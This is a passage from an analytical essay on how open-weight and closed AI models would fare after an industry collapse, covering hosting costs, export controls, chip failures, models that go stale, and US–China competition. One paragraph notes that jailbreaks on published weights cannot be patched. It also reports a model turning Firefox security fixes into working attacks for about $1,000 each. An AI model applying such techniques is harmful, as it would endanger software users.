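| 10 trillion, half a byte each | 5,000 GB | 63 | $2.5 million |

Counterpoint Research (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3. The last row is the top of the range Alibaba said in September it planned to build, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Newer chips hold more than twice as much memory, so fewer are needed.

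Seven chips leave only 60 gigabytes for working memory, so a sensible buyer would get a standard eight-chip server for $320,000. Spread over five years and with electricity added, that comes to about $72,000 a year. At the 4,200 tokens a second in the earlier example, the server could produce about 120 million tokens in an eight-hour day. That would serve 120 workers using a million tokens a day each, at $600 per worker per year. An engineer to maintain it, at an assumed $150,000 a year, would raise that to about $1,850.

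Renting is cheaper for an office that needs the server only in working hours. At $3 per chip-hour, 2,000 hours a year cost $48,000, and the price could fall a long way in a glut. A hospital, a university department or a company with a hundred staff could therefore afford a large open-weight model. Households could afford only a smaller one. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter. One programmer commenting on the forum post sometimes chose a model of that size over Opus 4.6, because it forced them to keep understanding the code.

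The world has plenty of chips for this purpose. If half of the $318 billion spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 went to chips at $40,000 each, it bought about 4 million, enough for 500,000 eight-chip servers. Running continuously, they could generate about 22,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth. But Goswami reports that the US accounted for 77% of the spending, so people in most other countries would have to rent from American owners, with the US government's permission.

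### The people

Many companies already run open-weight models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, that DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families, and that Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model.

Serving a model well takes more skill than using it. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. If many customers do the same, the engineers who can keep a large model fast and reliable work for fairly few hosting companies. A collapse that bankrupted those companies would scatter their staff. Others could learn the work, since much of the software is public, but users might have months of slower and less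 reliable service first.

### If developers stop publishing

If developers stop publishing weights, the capability of openly available models stays where it is but no longer rises. They give up revenue by publishing, in return for wide adoption and trust, and that becomes harder to justify when money is short.

Chinese companies may already be moving away from open weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China's open-weight strategy had entered its "monetization phase" and that the US had no open-weight alternative that could compete on price and performance. What would stay usable after a collapse therefore depends heavily on a few Chinese companies.

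What stays usable also depends on Chinese policy. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get a licence to export the weights of large models. ChinaTalk lists three thresholds, any one of which would trigger the requirement: at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, at least two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had passed two trillion parameters.

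China's draft AI export controls exempt technology that is already public, so they could not reduce the capability that would stay usable after a collapse. They also give companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. According to The Straits Times, exports of open-source AI could qualify for automatic licences. Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply of open AI, but is not doing so.

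American law could restrict use instead. The House report recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Trump administration had considered requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but had stopped short of restricting them. A ban couldn't erase existing copies, but law-abiding organisations would have to stop using them. On Epoch's list from May, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the stronger American open-weight models, scored 140.8, against 151.6 for Kimi K2.6. A power company that had to replace Kimi with gpt-oss would have been using a model that scored about 11 points lower. Amazon's Ergo may since have narrowed that gap.

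### Closed weights in a bankruptcy

If Anthropic or OpenAI failed, its model weights would be among its most valuable assets, so creditors would want to preserve and sell them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell Claude and could probably serve it for a new owner. Deletion is very unlikely. A long ownership dispute is more plausible, and users would lose access to the model until a court settled it.

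Governments could also block a sale. The US put Fable 5 under export controls in June 2026 and might object to a foreign buyer. China's draft rules cover the transfer of restricted technology to a foreign owner, and ChinaTalk describes an earlier case in which Beijing had Meta reverse its purchase of Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

Labs protect closed weights from theft by keeping few copies on isolated computers. This secrecy adds a small risk, because an accident or a hostile insider is more dangerous to these weights than to an open-weight model with thousands of copies.

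### Chips that fail and chips that never arrive

Meta's 2024 paper on training Llama 3 reports 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in their memory over 54 days on about 16,000 chips. That is equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing each year. This rate overstates permanent losses, because engineers can fix some faults by resetting or repairing the chip, but old chips may fail more often than the new ones Meta was using.

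If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, 62% would still work after five years and 39% after ten. Someone with a single eight-chip server would be at greater risk, because the chance that all eight chips last a year is only 47%. If the model fits on seven chips, the server could survive one failure, and the chance that it can still run the model after a year rises to 84%. A data centre can move working chips between servers, so shared capacity would last much longer than scattered machines.

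Replacing AI chips depends heavily on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced ones. A war or blockade would cut off most new supply at once, and TSMC's Arizona factories could not quickly make up the loss. Existing chips would keep working, so the best available capability need not fall. But customers would compete for a shrinking stock, the price of renting chips would rise, and capability per dollar would probably fall.

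Ordinary servers could still run large models, though slowly. Many of these models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token needs only a small part of the weights. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that it uses about 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters at a time, or 4%. A trillion-parameter model that used the same share, stored at half a byte per parameter, would read about 20 gigabytes per token. A good server without AI chips can read perhaps 500 gigabytes a second, enough for 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. It would serve only a few users at a time, so such servers could preserve a capability but not the present volume of use.

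### Models that nobody updates

The world keeps changing after a model's training ends. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021) tested language models on text written after their training data ended. The models did worse the later the text was written. Making them larger didn't solve the problem, but updating them with new text reduced it.

Users can make up for much of a model's outdated knowledge by giving it current documents or letting it search the web. For example, a model trained in 2026 has never seen a programming tool released in 2028, but it can read the manual. This gets harder each year because the list of changes grows, and long documents take up the model's working memory.

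A model's security is harder to patch from outside. UK AISI points out that developers can't improve the safeguards on weights they have already published, so a trick that gets past them will always work on that version. The lack of updates hurts attackers much less. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes supplied the new information, so an attacker could probably keep doing this with the same weights for years.

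A company can update an open-weight model with further training, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's, for far less than the cost of training a new one. If nobody paid for that training, the model could fall out of use, as the expert systems did, but this would take longer because the model can use new information without any change to its weights.

### Whether Chinese developers would take the lead

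Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a crash in Western AI would help China. American companies would cut staff, raise prices and focus on wealthy customers and defence contracts. Chinese developers, with more varied funding and cheaper open models, would win the customers left behind, especially in poorer countries. Once a country had built its services on Chinese models, switching would be expensive.

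The article's claim that language models were reaching a plateau has not held up, since the top score on Epoch's index had risen by about 5 points by the end of May 2026. But the rest of the argument requires only that Western investors lose patience before Chinese backers do.

The main objection is that Chinese developers are short of chips. ChinaTalk puts their largest training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, while Epoch's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 25 times that. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai (Zhipu) has reportedly delayed releases since Washington tightened its rules on Chinese companies renting chips elsewhere in Asia.

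Chinese progress may also depend on American models. The House committee says much of it comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, though several leading Chinese labs deny relying on this. If the committee is right, a crash that halted American development would leave Chinese labs with no new American models to copy. They could probably match the last ones but would find it harder to go further.

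So a crash would be more likely to leave Chinese developers with the most users than with the best model. They could win users with the weights they have already published, which run on other companies' chips, as long as Beijing allows new releases and foreign governments don't ban the models. They would need far more compute to build the best model. A crash might leave American-made chips idle and cheap, but Chinese labs could rent them only if Washington let them. Tom's Hardware reports that the tighter rules have already left spare capacity in Asia that Chinese companies can't use.
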